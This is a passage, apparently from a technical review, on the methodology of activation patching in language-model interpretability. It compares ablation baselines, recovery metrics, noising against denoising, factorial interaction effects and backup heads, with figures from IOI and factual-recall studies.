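The patch restored 2.2 of the 4.1 logits that the corruption removed across the two prompts, so the ratio of the means, 1.1/2.05 or 0.54, best measures how much of the total effect it recovers. The mean of the two ratios is 1.25, which suggests that the patch restores more than the whole behaviour, and the clipped mean is 0.75. Both give equal weight to the second prompt, where the corruption hardly changed anything. A shift of 0.1 logits in that prompt's patched score would change its recovery by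 1, compared with 0.025 for the first prompt.

This happens on real IOI prompts too. In *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024) measured the circuit's logit difference on each prompt as a percentage of the full model's. A few prompts had values in the tens of thousands of percent. Averaging these percentages gave substantially higher results than averaging the logit differences first, which is how Wang and colleagues got their figure of 87%.

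Clipping prevents such extremes but changes the estimand. A confidence sequence for clipped recovery is valid for the mean clipped recovery, which can be far from either of the other averages. Clipping also hides overshoot. One circuit in *Incremental Sentence Processing Mechanisms in Autoregressive Transformer Language Models* (2024) had a logit difference 3.48 times that of the full model, which clipping would have reduced to at most 1. Miller and colleagues also found a median well over 100% for one version of the IOI test. If raw recoveries in Asiaee's experiment often exceeded 1, clipping would partly explain why the scores were so close together and were certified so quickly.

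Clipping negative recoveries to 0 can make a useless component look helpful. If a patch has recoveries of 0.3 and −0.3 equally often, its mean recovery is 0 but its clipped mean is 0.15. If the model scores higher on the corrupted prompt than on the clean one, the gap is negative, and lowering the score counts as recovery.

A researcher can test a ratio of means without dividing within each prompt. If the average gap is positive, for example, they can test whether the ratio exceeds 0.90 by computing restored − 0.90 × gap for every prompt and checking whether the average is above zero. These differences have no natural bounds, so the Hoeffding and betting intervals don't apply directly. The asymptotic confidence sequences in *Time-uniform central limit theory and asymptotic confidence sequences* (2021) don't require bounds, and their width adapts to the variance, but they are only approximately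 valid and need a reasonably large sample before the first check.

### How many templates a claim needs

The betting method assumes that the next score has the same expected value whatever the earlier scores were. A script that finishes one template before starting the next breaks this assumption and could certify a high recovery while still on an easy template. Drawing a template at random for each prompt solves the problem. *Knowing When to Stop* (2026), a paper on stopping rules for language model evaluations, notes that the evaluation framework inspect_ai does not shuffle test items by default.

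Random order makes the interval valid for the average over the templates in the study, but the 15 IOI templates are too few to certify a claim about new templates. Suppose a patch had perfect recovery on 90% of all possible templates and none on the rest, for an average of 0.90. A random sample of 15 would miss every failing template about 21% of the time. Even if every sampled template shows perfect recovery, it takes 29 templates to bring that chance below 5%. With Asiaee's limit on bets, it takes 64. The cluster-robust confidence sequences in *Anytime-Valid Inference in Conjoint Experiments* treat each survey respondent as one unit and could do the same with templates, but they rely on a large number of units.

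Kadu and colleagues preregistered a replication that used templates as the unit of analysis. They took three new prompts from each of eight IOI templates and summarised each template by its median. All eight templates met the team's criteria for how little one head's effect changed when they altered an earlier head. If the eight were a random sample of possible templates, the 95% upper confidence bound on the failure rate for new templates would still be 31%.

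## Experiments that change the replacement activation

Researchers use at least six kinds of baseline distribution, and a head or circuit that looks essential under one can look dispensable under another.

### Six kinds of replacement

A component's activation on a prompt is the sum of its average over a reference set of prompts and its deviation from that average. *Thinking Sparks!* (2025), a study of attention heads in reasoning models, uses this split to compare zero ablation, which removes both parts, with mean ablation, which removes only the deviation. The other replacements also differ in how they change these two parts.

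| Replacement | Removes | Leaves or adds | Unnatural states | Question |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | The whole activation | Nothing | Likely if the average is far from zero | Does the model need any output from this component? |
| Mean | The prompt's deviation from the average | Whatever the reference prompts share | Possible, because no prompt may produce the average | Does this component's variation between prompts matter? |
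| Gaussian noise on the input | Some information about the noised words | The other words and a trace of the noised ones | Likely if the noise is strong | Which components can restore the answer when key words are garbled? |
| Resampled from a random prompt | Everything specific to the prompt | Adds the donor's own information | Possible, if the donor's value clashes with the rest of the run | Would this component's output from any similar prompt do? |
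| Matched counterfactual | The detail that differs between two prompts | Keeps what they share and adds the opposite detail | Less likely than with the others | Does this component carry that detail? |
| Optimal constant | Everything specific to the prompt | Adds a fixed value chosen to do the least damage | Possible, because the value need not be a natural one | How well could the model do without this component's information? |

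Zero and mean ablation are nearly the same experiment in models whose average activations are close to zero. *Different types of syntactic agreement recruit the same units* (2025) removed the units that respond most to grammatical agreement and compared the loss of accuracy under the two methods. The correlation between the two losses was 0.988 to 0.999 in five model families with near-zero averages, but only 0.541 in GPT-2, whose averages are often far from zero.

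Mean ablation usually disrupts a model less than inserting activations from random prompts. *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025) used mean ablation to test circuits, and found early on that a resampling test was much harder to pass. The paper also lists known objections to mean ablation, which can put the model in an unnatural state, affect performance unpredictably and remove variation that the model depends on.

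Replacing an activation with one from a matched counterfactual can reduce accuracy more than zeroing it, because the counterfactual adds misleading information. In *Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models* (2026), counterfactual replacement lowered accuracy more than mean or zero ablation did in a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model. A larger drop therefore doesn't mean that the component carries more information than mean or zero ablation would indicate. The choice of counterfactual also defines the task. Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025) point out in *MIB* that if the IOI counterfactual replaces a name with a random one, the task becomes choosing the right name over a random name.

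### Does it matter if the state is unnatural?

Even values copied from real prompts can produce a state that no prompt produces. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (Grant, Han et al., 2025) proves this for patches that replace some coordinates of an activation and keep the others. Suppose the natural activations fill a disc of radius 1, with (1, 0) and (0, 1) on its edge. Taking the first coordinate from one point and the second from the other gives (1, 1), which is outside the disc, 1.41 from the centre. This can happen with any shape except a box aligned with the coordinate axes. Replacing the whole activation avoids the problem at that point in the network, but later layers still combine values from two different prompts.

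Grant and colleagues consider a patched activation that departs from natural activations harmless if the departure does not affect later layers. It is pernicious if it activates a pathway that natural prompts never use, because the patch can then produce the expected answer through the wrong mechanism.

Distance from natural activations is a poor test of whether an intervention's success depends on a hidden pathway. In *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, Liu and Chen (2026) added hidden pathways to four language models. The pathways were silent on every test prompt, so the models behaved as before. They then ran 1.4 million interventions and switched the pathways off to find which successes had depended on them. To measure how well a distance score identified these successes, they used AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen hidden-pathway success scores higher than an ordinary one, which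 is 0.5 by chance. On a pronoun task, two common distance scores had AUROCs of 0.21 to 0.46, so the hidden-pathway successes tended to be closer to natural activations than the ordinary ones.

The problem seems rare in models without planted pathways. In GPT-2 and Pythia, at most 0.8% of successful interventions depended on later units leaving their usual range. In Qwen2.5-7B, the figure was about 30% on subject-verb agreement for a trained intervention that could not use the directions that normally carry the answer. These figures include only the cases the test detected, and it often misses those in which every unit stays within its usual range but the combination is unusual.

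### Gaussian noise against token replacement

Zhang and Nanda (2023), in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, ran an early systematic comparison of two corruption methods. The first, which Meng and colleagues had used, adds strong Gaussian noise to the input vectors of the key words. The second, symmetric token replacement, swaps the key words for similar ones of the same length, such as "The Colosseum" for "The Eiffel Tower". They corrupted prompts with each method and denoised individual heads or groups of layers.

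The factual recall experiment used 145 pairs of prompts and GPT-2 XL, restoring five neighbouring MLP layers at a time at the last token of the subject. The effects peaked clearly around layer 16 with Gaussian noise, but that peak barely stood out with token replacement. Across different numbers of restored layers, the peak was two to five times as high with noise as with token replacement. On some arithmetic tasks in another model, however, token replacement gave more concentrated effects than noise.

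Their second experiment used 500 IOI prompts and GPT-2 small. They corrupted the second mention of the repeated name, patched each attention head in turn, and counted a head as detected if its effect was more than two standard deviations from the mean across heads. The two corruption methods detected different heads. With noise, head 10 in layer 0 appeared harmful on two of the three metrics, although Wang and colleagues had found that it helps by detecting the repeated name.

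Zhang and Nanda suspected that noise disrupts the model's internal mechanisms as well as removing information. On clean prompts, the name-copying heads put an average of 0.58 of their attention on the correct name. With noise, they split it almost evenly between the two names (0.26 and 0.21). On its own, this is weak evidence of disruption, because losing the information about which name occurs twice would also produce an even split. Stronger evidence comes from restoring the heads that steer the name-copying heads away from the repeated name. This recovered the full logit difference after token replacement (1.04, where 1 is complete recovery) but only 0.49 of it after noise.

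The results also depended on which words were corrupted. Corrupting the second mention of the repeated name missed most of the three main name-copying heads, while corrupting the first mention and the other name revealed all three under almost every combination of method and metric.

### Probability against logit difference

Zhang and Nanda also compared metrics. In the factual-recall experiment, they summed the effects over all layers at the subject's last token and divided by the sum for its middle tokens.

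| Corruption | Ratio measured in probability | Ratio measured in logit difference |
|---|---|---|
| Token replacement | 4.33 | 1.22 |
| Gaussian noise | 1.74 | 0.77 |

Meng and colleagues concluded that the model recalls the fact at the last token of the subject. Three of the four ratios favour that token, but by very different amounts. The fourth favours the middle tokens.

Using probability as the metric can also hide harmful components. On IOI prompts corrupted by token replacement, the right name had an average probability of only 0.03, so no patch could lower that average by more than 0.03. The average head had an effect of 0.003 with a standard deviation of 0.015, so the threshold for detecting a harmful head, two standard deviations below the mean, was −0.027. Head 10 in layer 11, which works against the right answer, had an effect of −0.022 and went undetected. The logit difference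 has no such floor, and it did detect this head. When Zhang and Nanda replaced all the names with unrelated ones, the probability of the right name fell to 0.0005, and the probability metric detected neither known harmful head.

Zhang and Nanda recommended token replacement and the logit difference, based on denoising experiments in models of up to 6 billion parameters. They left the comparison with noising to future work. Mueller and colleagues later adopted the logit difference and matched counterfactual prompts in their benchmark, MIB.

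### The optimal constant

Matched prompts are hard to construct for many behaviours, and a random donor can mislead the model. Li and Janson, in *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, proposed in 2024 to replace the component with the constant that does the least damage. Write M(X) for the model's output on prompt X and M(X, a) for its output with the component fixed at a. The optimal constant is

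a* = the value of a that minimises E[L(M(X, a), M(X))],

where the loss L measures how far the two outputs differ and the average is over the task's prompts.

Li and Janson distinguish two ways in which a replacement can increase the model's loss. Deletion removes information about the prompt, and spoofing adds false or inconsistent information. Any replacement drawn independently of the prompt deletes all the information about that prompt in the component's activation. Let g(a) be the expected loss when the constant a replaces the activation, and let a* be the constant that minimizes g. If such a replacement is random, its expected loss is an average of g(a) over the possible replacements, so it can't be lower than g(a*). Zero, mean and resample ablation therefore never have a lower expected loss than the optimal constant, and Li and Janson attribute the excess entirely to spoofing. The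 proof doesn't cover matched counterfactuals, which depend on the prompt and may preserve useful information about it.

There is no formula for a*, so Li and Janson start from the component's mean on the task and improve it by stochastic gradient descent on the loss. Because a* is a vector with many fitted numbers, a study should fit it on one set of prompts and measure the effect on another. Otherwise, the damage will look smaller than it would on new data.

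They compared the methods on the heads and MLPs of GPT-2 small, using the IOI task.

| Replacement | Optimal constant's loss as a share of this method's (median component) | Rank correlation with counterfactual ablation |
|---|---|---|
| Zero | 11.1% | 0.590 |
| Mean | 33.0% | 0.825 |
| Resampled | 17.7% | 0.828 |
| Mean over counterfactual prompts | 31.7% | 0.833 |
| Optimal constant | 100% | 0.907 |
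| Matched counterfactual | 88.9% | 1 |

The first column shows how large the differences are, but the direction of most of them was certain in advance because the optimal constant is chosen to minimise this loss. The rank correlations are better evidence. They show that the optimal constant gives the ranking of components closest to the one from matched counterfactuals, without needing matched prompts.

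The effect on circuits was just as large. When everything outside the circuit was ablated, the best 1000-edge IOI circuit had 32% less loss with optimal constants than with counterfactuals, 62% less than with means and 88% less than with resampling. With optimal constants, the best automatically found circuit had 29% less loss than the circuit of the same size that Wang and colleagues found by hand, while with the other methods, automatically found circuits with fewer edges had 84% to 85% less loss than the manual one. Li and Janson count this in favour of optimal ablation because a carefully studied circuit should score well, but their argument depends on how strong the evidence for the manual circuit is.

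They also used a fitted constant instead of Gaussian noise to corrupt the subject in factual-recall prompts, fitting it on 60% of the data and testing on the rest. In GPT-2 XL, restoring attention layers 30 to 34 at the last token recovered 42.6% of the lost probability, while the highest peak with noise was 20.2%. For groups of layers centred on layers 15 to 23, average recovery was 1.7% with the constant and 7.0% with noise. The constant concentrated the effect in fewer layers, which helps narrow a search but doesn't prove that those layers store the fact.

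### Later comparisons

Mueller and colleagues found no advantage for optimal constants when they used attribution patching to search for circuits. On MIB's measure of departure from the full model, where lower is better, IOI circuits in GPT-2 small scored 0.03 when found with counterfactuals, 0.29 with means and 0.30 with optimal constants. In Qwen-2.5, the scores were closer, at 0.15 with counterfactuals, 0.18 with means and 0.16 with optimal constants.

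This test favours counterfactuals, as Mueller and colleagues note, because the evaluation itself used counterfactual replacements. They also fitted the constants before searching for a circuit, whereas Li and Janson adjusted the constants and the circuit together. One part of the benchmark avoids the first problem by using a model trained to contain a known circuit and scoring how well each method separates that circuit's edges from the others. Means scored 0.78 and optimal constants 0.77, slightly ahead of counterfactuals at 0.73. One model isn't enough to establish a ranking, but the result suggests that much of the counterfactuals' lead came from using the same replacement in the search and the test.

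*Matryoshka attribution* (2026) reports a similar dependence. Gradient methods that found good circuits under counterfactual replacement did much worse when the test used zero ablation.

Zhang, Geng and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Circuit Evaluation*, kept the circuits fixed and changed only the replacement. The manual IOI circuit recovered 0.956 of the model's performance with means, 0.906 with optimal constants and 0.644 with resampled activations. But it reproduced more of the full model's errors with resampling (40.6%) than with means (15.2%) or optimal constants (10.0%). Part of that gain is probably chance. Resampling also lowered agreement on prompts the model gets right, from 99.5% with means to 91.2%, and a noisier circuit will sometimes give the same wrong answer as the model by accident.

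### Noise strength and other settings

Méloux and colleagues added Gaussian noise to the input vectors of GPT-2 small at nine amplitudes from 0.01 to 5 and searched for circuits at each one. The overlap between circuits varied most, relative to its average, at an amplitude near 0.2. They conclude that a circuit depends on the strength of the perturbation.

The experiment mixes the effect of the noise draw with the effect of the noise amplitude. Different draws at the same amplitude can give different circuits, and averaging over more draws would reduce that variation. Changing the amplitude changes the quantity being estimated. The peak near 0.2 appears to describe circuits found at the same amplitude, so it mainly shows where the results depend most on the draw. Measuring the effect of amplitude would require comparing circuits across amplitudes, each averaged over many draws.

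They also changed the replacement activation, the way of combining scores over prompts, and the gradient method that estimates the scores. For each task in Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, they compared the circuits from seven configurations with the "median circuit", which one of the seven produced. The lowest Jaccard overlaps were between small circuits. For greater-than, circuits of 10 and 28 edges shared three edges (an overlap of 0.086), and for IOI, circuits of 9 and 6 edges shared one (0.071).

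The low overlap on greater-than came mostly from how the scores were combined. One configuration used mean replacements and summed the scores, which gave a 28-edge circuit, while the other used counterfactuals and took the median, which gave a 10-edge circuit. A third configuration used counterfactuals but still summed the scores. It produced 16 edges and had an overlap of 0.571 with the 28-edge circuit. This equals 16/28, so all 16 edges were in the larger circuit, and changing the replacement had only made the circuit smaller. The 10-edge circuit shares only three edges with the 28-edge one, so it can share at most three with these 16, for an overlap of at most 0.13. Switching from the sum to the median was therefore enough to produce an almost entirely different circuit.

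In GPT-2 small, mean and counterfactual replacements gave the same 20-edge IOI circuit, but a different gradient method gave a five-edge circuit that shared only one edge with it. Overlap can also be low purely because two circuits differ in size. In the base version of Llama, one IOI circuit had 448 edges and contained all seven edges of the median circuit, yet their overlap was 7/448, or 0.016.

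The replacement also affects the score of a fixed circuit. On IOI in Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, two configurations selected the same six edges. The circuit's answers differed from the full model's on 69% of prompts with counterfactual replacements and on 82% with per-position averages. Both error rates are so high that we can learn little about the model from the choice of edges on this task.

### More donors or a different baseline

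Drawing more donors makes the estimate for one baseline distribution more precise, while switching to another distribution changes the estimand.

Mean ablation and resampling are easy to confuse because both involve an average over donors. Resampling averages the effects of many donor activations, while mean ablation measures the effect of their average. Suppose a head outputs +1 or −1 equally often, and later layers use only the output's size, so that the logit difference is 4a² for an output a. Every natural output gives a logit difference of 4, so resampling finds no effect. The mean output is 0, which the head never produces, and mean ablation lowers the logit difference by 4. Both results are correct, and they would still differ with unlimited data. Resampling shows that the head's variation between prompts doesn't matter here, while mean ablation shows that later layers need an output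 of the usual size.

### Dividing a budget between prompts and donors

Once the baseline is fixed, a researcher can spend computation on more prompts or on more donors for each prompt. Suppose a study uses n independent prompts and draws r new donors for each. Let σp² be the variance between prompts in their true average effect, and σd² the variance between donors on the same prompt. Each prompt's estimated effect then has variance σp² + σd²/r, and averaging over n prompts gives

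variance = σp²/n + σd²/(nr).

More prompts reduce both terms, but more donors per prompt reduce only the second. If each patched run takes the same compute and nothing else takes any, a fixed compute budget fixes the total nr, and r = 1 is best.

Extra donors make sense when prompts are expensive. Let c be the cost of one prompt and k the cost of each donor for it, so that the total cost is C = n(c + rk). Replacing n by C/(c + rk) gives

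variance = (c + rk)(σp² + σd²/r)/C.

After multiplying out, only two terms in the numerator depend on r: rkσp² and cσd²/r. Their product is constant, so their sum is smallest when they are equal, which gives

r = (σd/σp) × √(c/k).

Suppose a study only uses prompts that the model answers correctly by a wide margin, and one generated prompt in eight qualifies. Each usable prompt takes eight forward passes, including its unpatched run. Each donor takes two, one to store its activations and one for the patched run. If σp is 0.5 and σd is 1.0, the best number of donors is 2 × √(8/2), or 4. The table shows what is possible with 1600 passes.

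| Donors per prompt | Passes per prompt | Prompts | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 160 | 0.088 |
| 2 | 12 | 133 | 0.075 |
| 4 | 16 | 100 | 0.071 |
| 8 | 24 | 66 | 0.075 |
| 16 | 40 | 40 | 0.088 |

Being off by a factor of two raises the standard error by only about 6%, so a rough estimate of the variances is enough. A pilot study with two donors per prompt can provide one. Half the average squared difference between a prompt's two effects estimates σd². Subtracting this from the variance of single-donor effects across prompts gives an estimate of σp².

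For a search through many components, one donor per prompt is usually best. If the same study patched all 144 heads of GPT-2 small, each donor would take 145 passes, and the formula would give 0.47 donors per prompt. The minimum is one, so the researcher should use one and spend the rest of the budget on more prompts.

### When every prompt uses the same donors

The formula assumes new donors for each prompt. Many studies instead store activations from a few donors and use them for every prompt. Some of a donor's influence is then the same on all prompts, for instance because its activation is unusually large. Call the variance of this common influence σg², and let σe² be the variance that depends on the particular pairing of prompt and donor, so that σd² = σg² + σe². With r donors shared by all n prompts,

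variance = σp²/n + σg²/r + σe²/(nr).

The middle term doesn't contain n. Adding prompts makes the estimate of the average effect of these particular donors more precise, but gives no information about other donors.

In the example, let σg² be 0.2 and σe² be 0.8. With 100 prompts and four shared donors, the variance is 0.0025 + 0.05 + 0.002, so the standard error is 0.233. With four new donors per prompt, it was 0.071. Even an unlimited number of prompts would only lower the shared-donor figure to 0.224. The usual formula, applied to the 100 prompt averages, would give 0.067, which is too low because the donor error shifts all the averages equally and doesn't add to their spread. A bootstrap that resamples only the prompts also leaves out this error.

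Reusing a few donors across prompts causes the problem, and a larger pool fixes most of it without requiring new donor runs for every prompt. With 200 stored donors and a random draw for each prompt, the common term falls to 0.2/200, or 0.001. Within each prompt, all components should still share a donor so that comparisons between them stay paired.

Mean ablation and optimal constants have a similar error. A mean computed from 20 reference prompts differs somewhat from the mean over all possible reference prompts, and every run includes that same error. A larger reference set reduces it. If researchers define the baseline as one particular stored vector, the difference is no longer sampling error, but the result applies only to that vector.

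Shared donors can make a dataset look larger than it is. Kadu and colleagues collected 185 sets of activations, but these came from only 38 groups that share clean activations, donor pools and task examples. When they divided the donors into training and test sets, 72 of the 185 sets still had a test donor with the same patched activations as a training donor. They say the split doesn't test new donor content. An analysis of these data should use no more than 38 independent units, and perhaps fewer, since the groups also share models and tasks.

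### One standard baseline or several

A single standard baseline makes results comparable. Mueller and colleagues fix one counterfactual for each prompt in their benchmark, so every circuit gets the same test and researchers can't pick the replacement that favors their method. This works well for a leaderboard, but it gives a built-in advantage to methods that search with the standard replacement, and a high score may not carry over to another test.

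A claim about a mechanism usually needs more than one baseline. In *Causal Localization of Evidence Effects in Transformers*, Li, Khargonekar and Shen (2026) measured how the counts of two symbols in a prompt shifted Pythia-410M's preference between two answer words. They scored each set of heads on how much of the shift disappeared when they set the heads' outputs to zero, and on how closely they could reproduce the shift by inserting average outputs from prompts with the opposite counts. They needed both tests because zeroing might remove the shift by disrupting the model, and inserting averages can change the answer even if other heads would preserve the shift without the tested heads. For one arrangement of the symbols, a single head scored 0.91 and 0.97 out of 1, while for another, a set of twelve heads scored only 0.66 and 0.76.

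Running several baselines also gives researchers more chances to find a favourable result. They can guard against this by listing the baselines before the experiment, stating which one matches the main claim, and reporting the results for all of them. *Size-Matched Nulls Reveal What Block Ablation Measures in MambaVision* (2026) notes that studies often leave the replacement value, metric and reference distribution implicit. These should also be declared in advance, along with any setting that controls the strength of the intervention, such as the noise amplitude or the swap probability in Asiaee's experiments. Méloux and colleagues recommend varying such settings over a range.

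The baselines on the list should test different things. Zero and mean ablation are different tests in GPT-2 but nearly the same test in a model whose average activations are near zero. For a head in the IOI circuit, a more informative list would be a matched counterfactual, to test whether the head carries the identity of the repeated name, and an optimal constant, to test how well the model does without any prompt-specific information from that head. The average of these two effects would not measure either property.

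The right statistical test depends on the claim. The claim that a head matters under every baseline on the list requires each 95% interval to exclude zero in the expected direction. It needs no correction for multiple tests, because the claim is unsupported if even one interval fails. A correction is needed for the claim that the head matters under at least one baseline, because each added baseline is another chance of a false positive.

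## Experiments that patch several components together

Patching one component at a time measures each component's effect while the others are unpatched. That effect may be much larger or smaller when the researcher also patches another component. A factorial design tests for this by running every combination of the interventions.

### Two heads, four runs

With two attention heads, A and B, a factorial design needs four runs per prompt. Suppose they give these logit differences.

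| | B intact | B patched |
|---|---|---|
| A intact | 3.0 | 2.8 |
| A patched | 2.9 | 0.5 |

Patching A alone lowers the logit difference by 0.1, and patching B alone lowers it by 0.2. A researcher who tested one head at a time would probably leave both out of the circuit. If the two effects simply added up, patching both heads would give 2.7, but it gives 0.5. The interaction is the size of that discrepancy:

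I = Y(both) − Y(A) − Y(B) + Y(neither) = 0.5 − 2.9 − 2.8 + 3.0 = −2.2.

A negative interaction means the two patches do more damage together than the sum of their separate effects. This happens when either head can produce the behaviour alone. If the behaviour needs both heads, the first patch breaks it and the second adds little, so the interaction is positive. *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models* (2025) calls these cases OR and AND gates, and shows that a circuit can be perfectly faithful with only one edge from each OR gate. A high faithfulness score therefore does not show that the circuit includes the alternative edges.

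The main effect of A is its average effect over both states of B. Patching A changes the logit difference by −0.1 when B is intact and by −2.3 when B is patched, so the main effect is −1.2, which equals the single-patch effect plus half the interaction. The main effect is a different estimand from the single-patch effect because half of its weight is on the effect of A in a model already damaged by patching B.

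Drug trials that test two treatments at once have the same ambiguity. *Reporting of Factorial Randomized Trials Extension of the CONSORT 2010 Statement* lists three ways to measure the effect of treatment A: everyone who got A against everyone who didn't, A alone against neither treatment, and both treatments against B alone. For the two heads, these give −1.2, −0.1 and −2.3. *Guidance for protocol content and reporting of factorial randomised trials* warns that trials often use the first comparison for efficiency when the real question is about A alone. Kahan, Morris and colleagues (2022), in *Estimands for factorial trials*, recommend stating how the other treatment enters the estimand, then checking the interaction to see whether the first comparison is a reasonable substitute. In patching, it would be a poor substitute whenever two heads can compensate for each other.

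### Noising and denoising as a factorial experiment

Comparing noising with denoising is already a factorial experiment, as Vaidyanathan and colleagues showed. One factor is the component. The other is everything that bypasses it, which for an attention head means the residual stream and the other heads in its layer. Each factor can take its value from the clean or the corrupted prompt, which gives four runs, and the interaction is

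I = Y(clean) − Y(noised) − Y(denoised) + Y(corrupted).

The interaction equals the fall in the score from noising minus the rise from denoising. Noising measures the component's effect with a clean bypass, and denoising measures it with a corrupted one. In the example from the first section, the four scores were 3.6, 2.4, −2.3 and −3.0, so the fall is 1.2, the rise is 0.7, and the interaction is 0.5.

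Vaidyanathan and colleagues also derived what determines the size of the gap. Let δ_M be the change in the component's output between the two prompts, δ_B the change in the bypass, and H the curvature of the output metric (its matrix of second derivatives), averaged over the region between the four runs. Then

I = δ_Mᵀ H δ_B.

The interaction is zero if the component or its bypass has the same value on both prompts, or if the rest of the network responds linearly. Otherwise it tends to grow as the prompts become less alike. In an experiment that moved six IOI heads gradually from their clean to their corrupted values, the interaction grew roughly in proportion to the distance moved.

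They then ranked all the attention heads in several models by each method and calculated the rank correlation, which is 1 if the two orders are identical and about 0 if they are unrelated.

| Task | Model | Rank correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Subject-verb agreement | GPT-2 small | 0.996 |
| IOI, names swapped | GPT-2 small | 0.919 |
| Gender bias | GPT-2 small | 0.603 |
| Greater-than | GPT-2 small | 0.513 |
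| IOI, unrelated names | GPT-2 small | 0.509 |
| IOI, unrelated names | GPT-2 medium | 0.15 |
| Greater-than | GPT-2 XL | 0.10 |

The agreement prompts differ in a single word, so both changes in the formula are small. The two IOI rows for GPT-2 small show how much the choice of corrupted prompt matters in one model. A rank correlation gives every head equal weight, so some of the disagreement may come from heads with effects near zero, whose order hardly matters, but important heads change rank too. The following results are for GPT-2 small on 1000 pairs of IOI prompts with unrelated names.

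| Head | Role | Rise from denoising | Fall from noising | Interaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Layer 9, head 9 | Copies the right name | 2.58 | 0.29 | −2.28 |
| Layer 9, head 6 | Copies the right name | 1.09 | −0.47 | −1.56 |
| Layer 8, head 6 | Steers copying away from the repeated name | −0.02 | 1.21 | 1.24 |
| Layer 5, head 5 | Helps detect the repeated name | 0.02 | 1.08 | 1.06 |
| Layer 10, head 7 | Works against the right name | −1.61 | −1.25 | 0.37 |

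The second head ranks 2nd of 144 by denoising but 142nd by noising, because corrupting it in an otherwise clean run raises the logit difference. The heads in layers 5 and 8 show the reverse pattern. They help to process repetition, but the corrupted prompts contain no repeated name, so restoring any one of these heads has almost no effect.

Denoising alone would miss most of the heads that handle repetition, and noising alone would underestimate the heads that copy the name. Using both takes one extra patched run per component and prompt, and the difference between the two measured effects estimates the interaction.

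### Backup heads

The IOI circuit has three main name-copying heads, called Name Movers, and eight backups. When Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026) ablated the three main heads in *Conditional Co-Ablation*, the average logit difference fell only from 2.57 to 2.29, while the backups' direct contribution to it rose from 0.57 to 1.68. Ablating the main heads and the backups together did 1.9 times as much damage as the sum of the separate effects. To check that the backups were compensating for the loss, they ablated the main heads again but held the backups at their original outputs. This lowered the logit difference by a further 0.57.

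Some backups respond much more than others. In the experiments by Vaidyanathan and colleagues, ablating the main heads increased the eight backups' individual effects by a total of 1.06 logits, and two of the backups accounted for 0.86 of that. One's effect on the logit difference rose from 0.05 to 0.31, and the other's rose from -0.36 to 0.24. Three of the four backups that most resemble the main heads barely changed, even though their interactions with the rest of the model were negative. Identifying a backup for a particular group of heads therefore requires an experiment on that group, because a negative interaction with the rest of the model is not enough evidence.

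Calling these heads "backups" suggests that the network reacts to damage. *Every Ablation Is a Dose* (2026) proposes instead that some components already counteract others in the intact model, and an ablation removes one side. The evidence comes from one True/False task, so it is unclear whether this also holds for IOI.

MLPs can also overlap in this way. On the greater-than task in GPT-2 small, ablating the layer 1 MLP lowers the score by 0.374, and ablating the layer 2 MLP lowers it by 0.517. Ablating both lowers it by 1.107, about 24% more than the sum of the two separate drops.

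### Ablating the circuit and everything else

Ablating all 144 heads in GPT-2 small lowered the logit difference by 3.68. This ablation was part of a factorial experiment whose two factors were the 26 heads of the IOI circuit and the other 118 heads. The table gives the change in logit difference.

| | Other heads intact | Other heads ablated |
|---|---|---|
| Circuit intact | 0 | −1.44 |
| Circuit ablated | −4.75 | −3.68 |

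Ablating every head does less damage than ablating only the circuit, and did so on 860 of the 1000 prompt pairs. The other heads help a little when the circuit is intact but push the model towards the wrong name when it is ablated, so removing them then raises the logit difference by about 1.1. The interaction is about +2.5 (Vaidyanathan and colleagues count damage as positive and report it as −2.52). A standard faithfulness test includes only the top row of this table, so it cannot detect that the other heads' effect reverses.

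The same experiment gives a rare measurement of how much pairing helps in a language model. The 95% intervals for the three ablations have half-widths of 0.15, 0.14 and 0.08. If each ablation had used its own 1000 prompt pairs, the interval for the interaction would have had a half-width of about 0.22, but the researchers ran all three on the same pairs and got 0.08. Matching that precision with separate prompts would take seven or eight times as many pairs per ablation. Calculating the interaction on each prompt and then averaging gives this precision automatically.

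Compiled test models mostly lack such interactions. Researchers often test circuit-finding methods on models built with Tracr, which converts a short program directly into transformer weights, so the true circuit is known. In 99 of 129 such programs, Vaidyanathan and colleagues found practically no interaction (below 0.00001) for any component or input. Tracr stores each variable in a separate part of the residual stream, and each operation reads only the variables it needs, so effects usually add up. A method that ranks components by single patches can therefore do well on these models and still miss backups in a trained one.

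### What single patches leave undetermined

The effect of a head is often useful for predicting what will happen after some other change to the model. Kadu and colleagues asked whether single patches could ever show that such a prediction is wrong. Take two components, A and B, and summarise their outputs by the numbers a and b, both 0 in the clean run. Suppose B depends on A, so that patching A makes B recompute to b = 0.5a. Now compare two hypotheses about the logit difference:

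- 3 + a + b
- 3 + a + b + 4a(b − 0.5a).

The extra term is zero when the researcher patches only A and lets B recompute, because then b = 0.5a, and when the researcher patches only B, because then a = 0. Patching either component alone therefore gives the same result under both hypotheses. But if the researcher sets both a and b to 1, the first hypothesis predicts 5 and the second predicts 7.

The number of such hidden terms grows with the number of components. A cubic polynomial in two variables has ten coefficients, and with linear connections single patches determine only seven combinations of them, leaving 30.0% of the possibilities untested. With five components, single patches determine 16 combinations of 56 coefficients, leaving 71.4% untested. Real connections are nonlinear, so fewer terms stay hidden. With the normalisation steps that transformers use, hidden terms start only at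 the fifth degree, and in the idealised softmax and gated connections that Kadu and colleagues analysed, no polynomial term stays hidden.

To test this in trained models, they analysed 185 captures from GPT-2 small, Qwen3-8B and Qwen3.5-9B on five tasks. Each capture recorded the states that one pair of attention layers reached under single and joint patching. Single patches always gave some information about every cubic term. But in 171 captures, the term that the connection between the layers made hardest to detect had a mean square more than ten times larger under joint patching than under single patching. In 180 captures, this ratio was higher than for 95% of randomly chosen terms. For a textbook interaction term that ignores the connection, the ratio exceeded ten in 144 captures.

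These counts measure how easily an experiment could detect an interaction if there were one, not whether the models contain any. The analysis was also post hoc. In 28 of the 38 groups of captures with shared prompts, every capture passed the tenfold mark.

Comparing designs fairly also requires the same range of intervention strengths. The single patches in this study went up to 50% beyond the donor's activation, while the first joint patches stopped at the donor's value. With these unequal ranges, joint patching seemed worse than single patching at detecting at least one term in 105 captures. That number fell to 9 after Kadu and colleagues gave both designs the same range. Matching the ranges is also an item on their reporting checklist.

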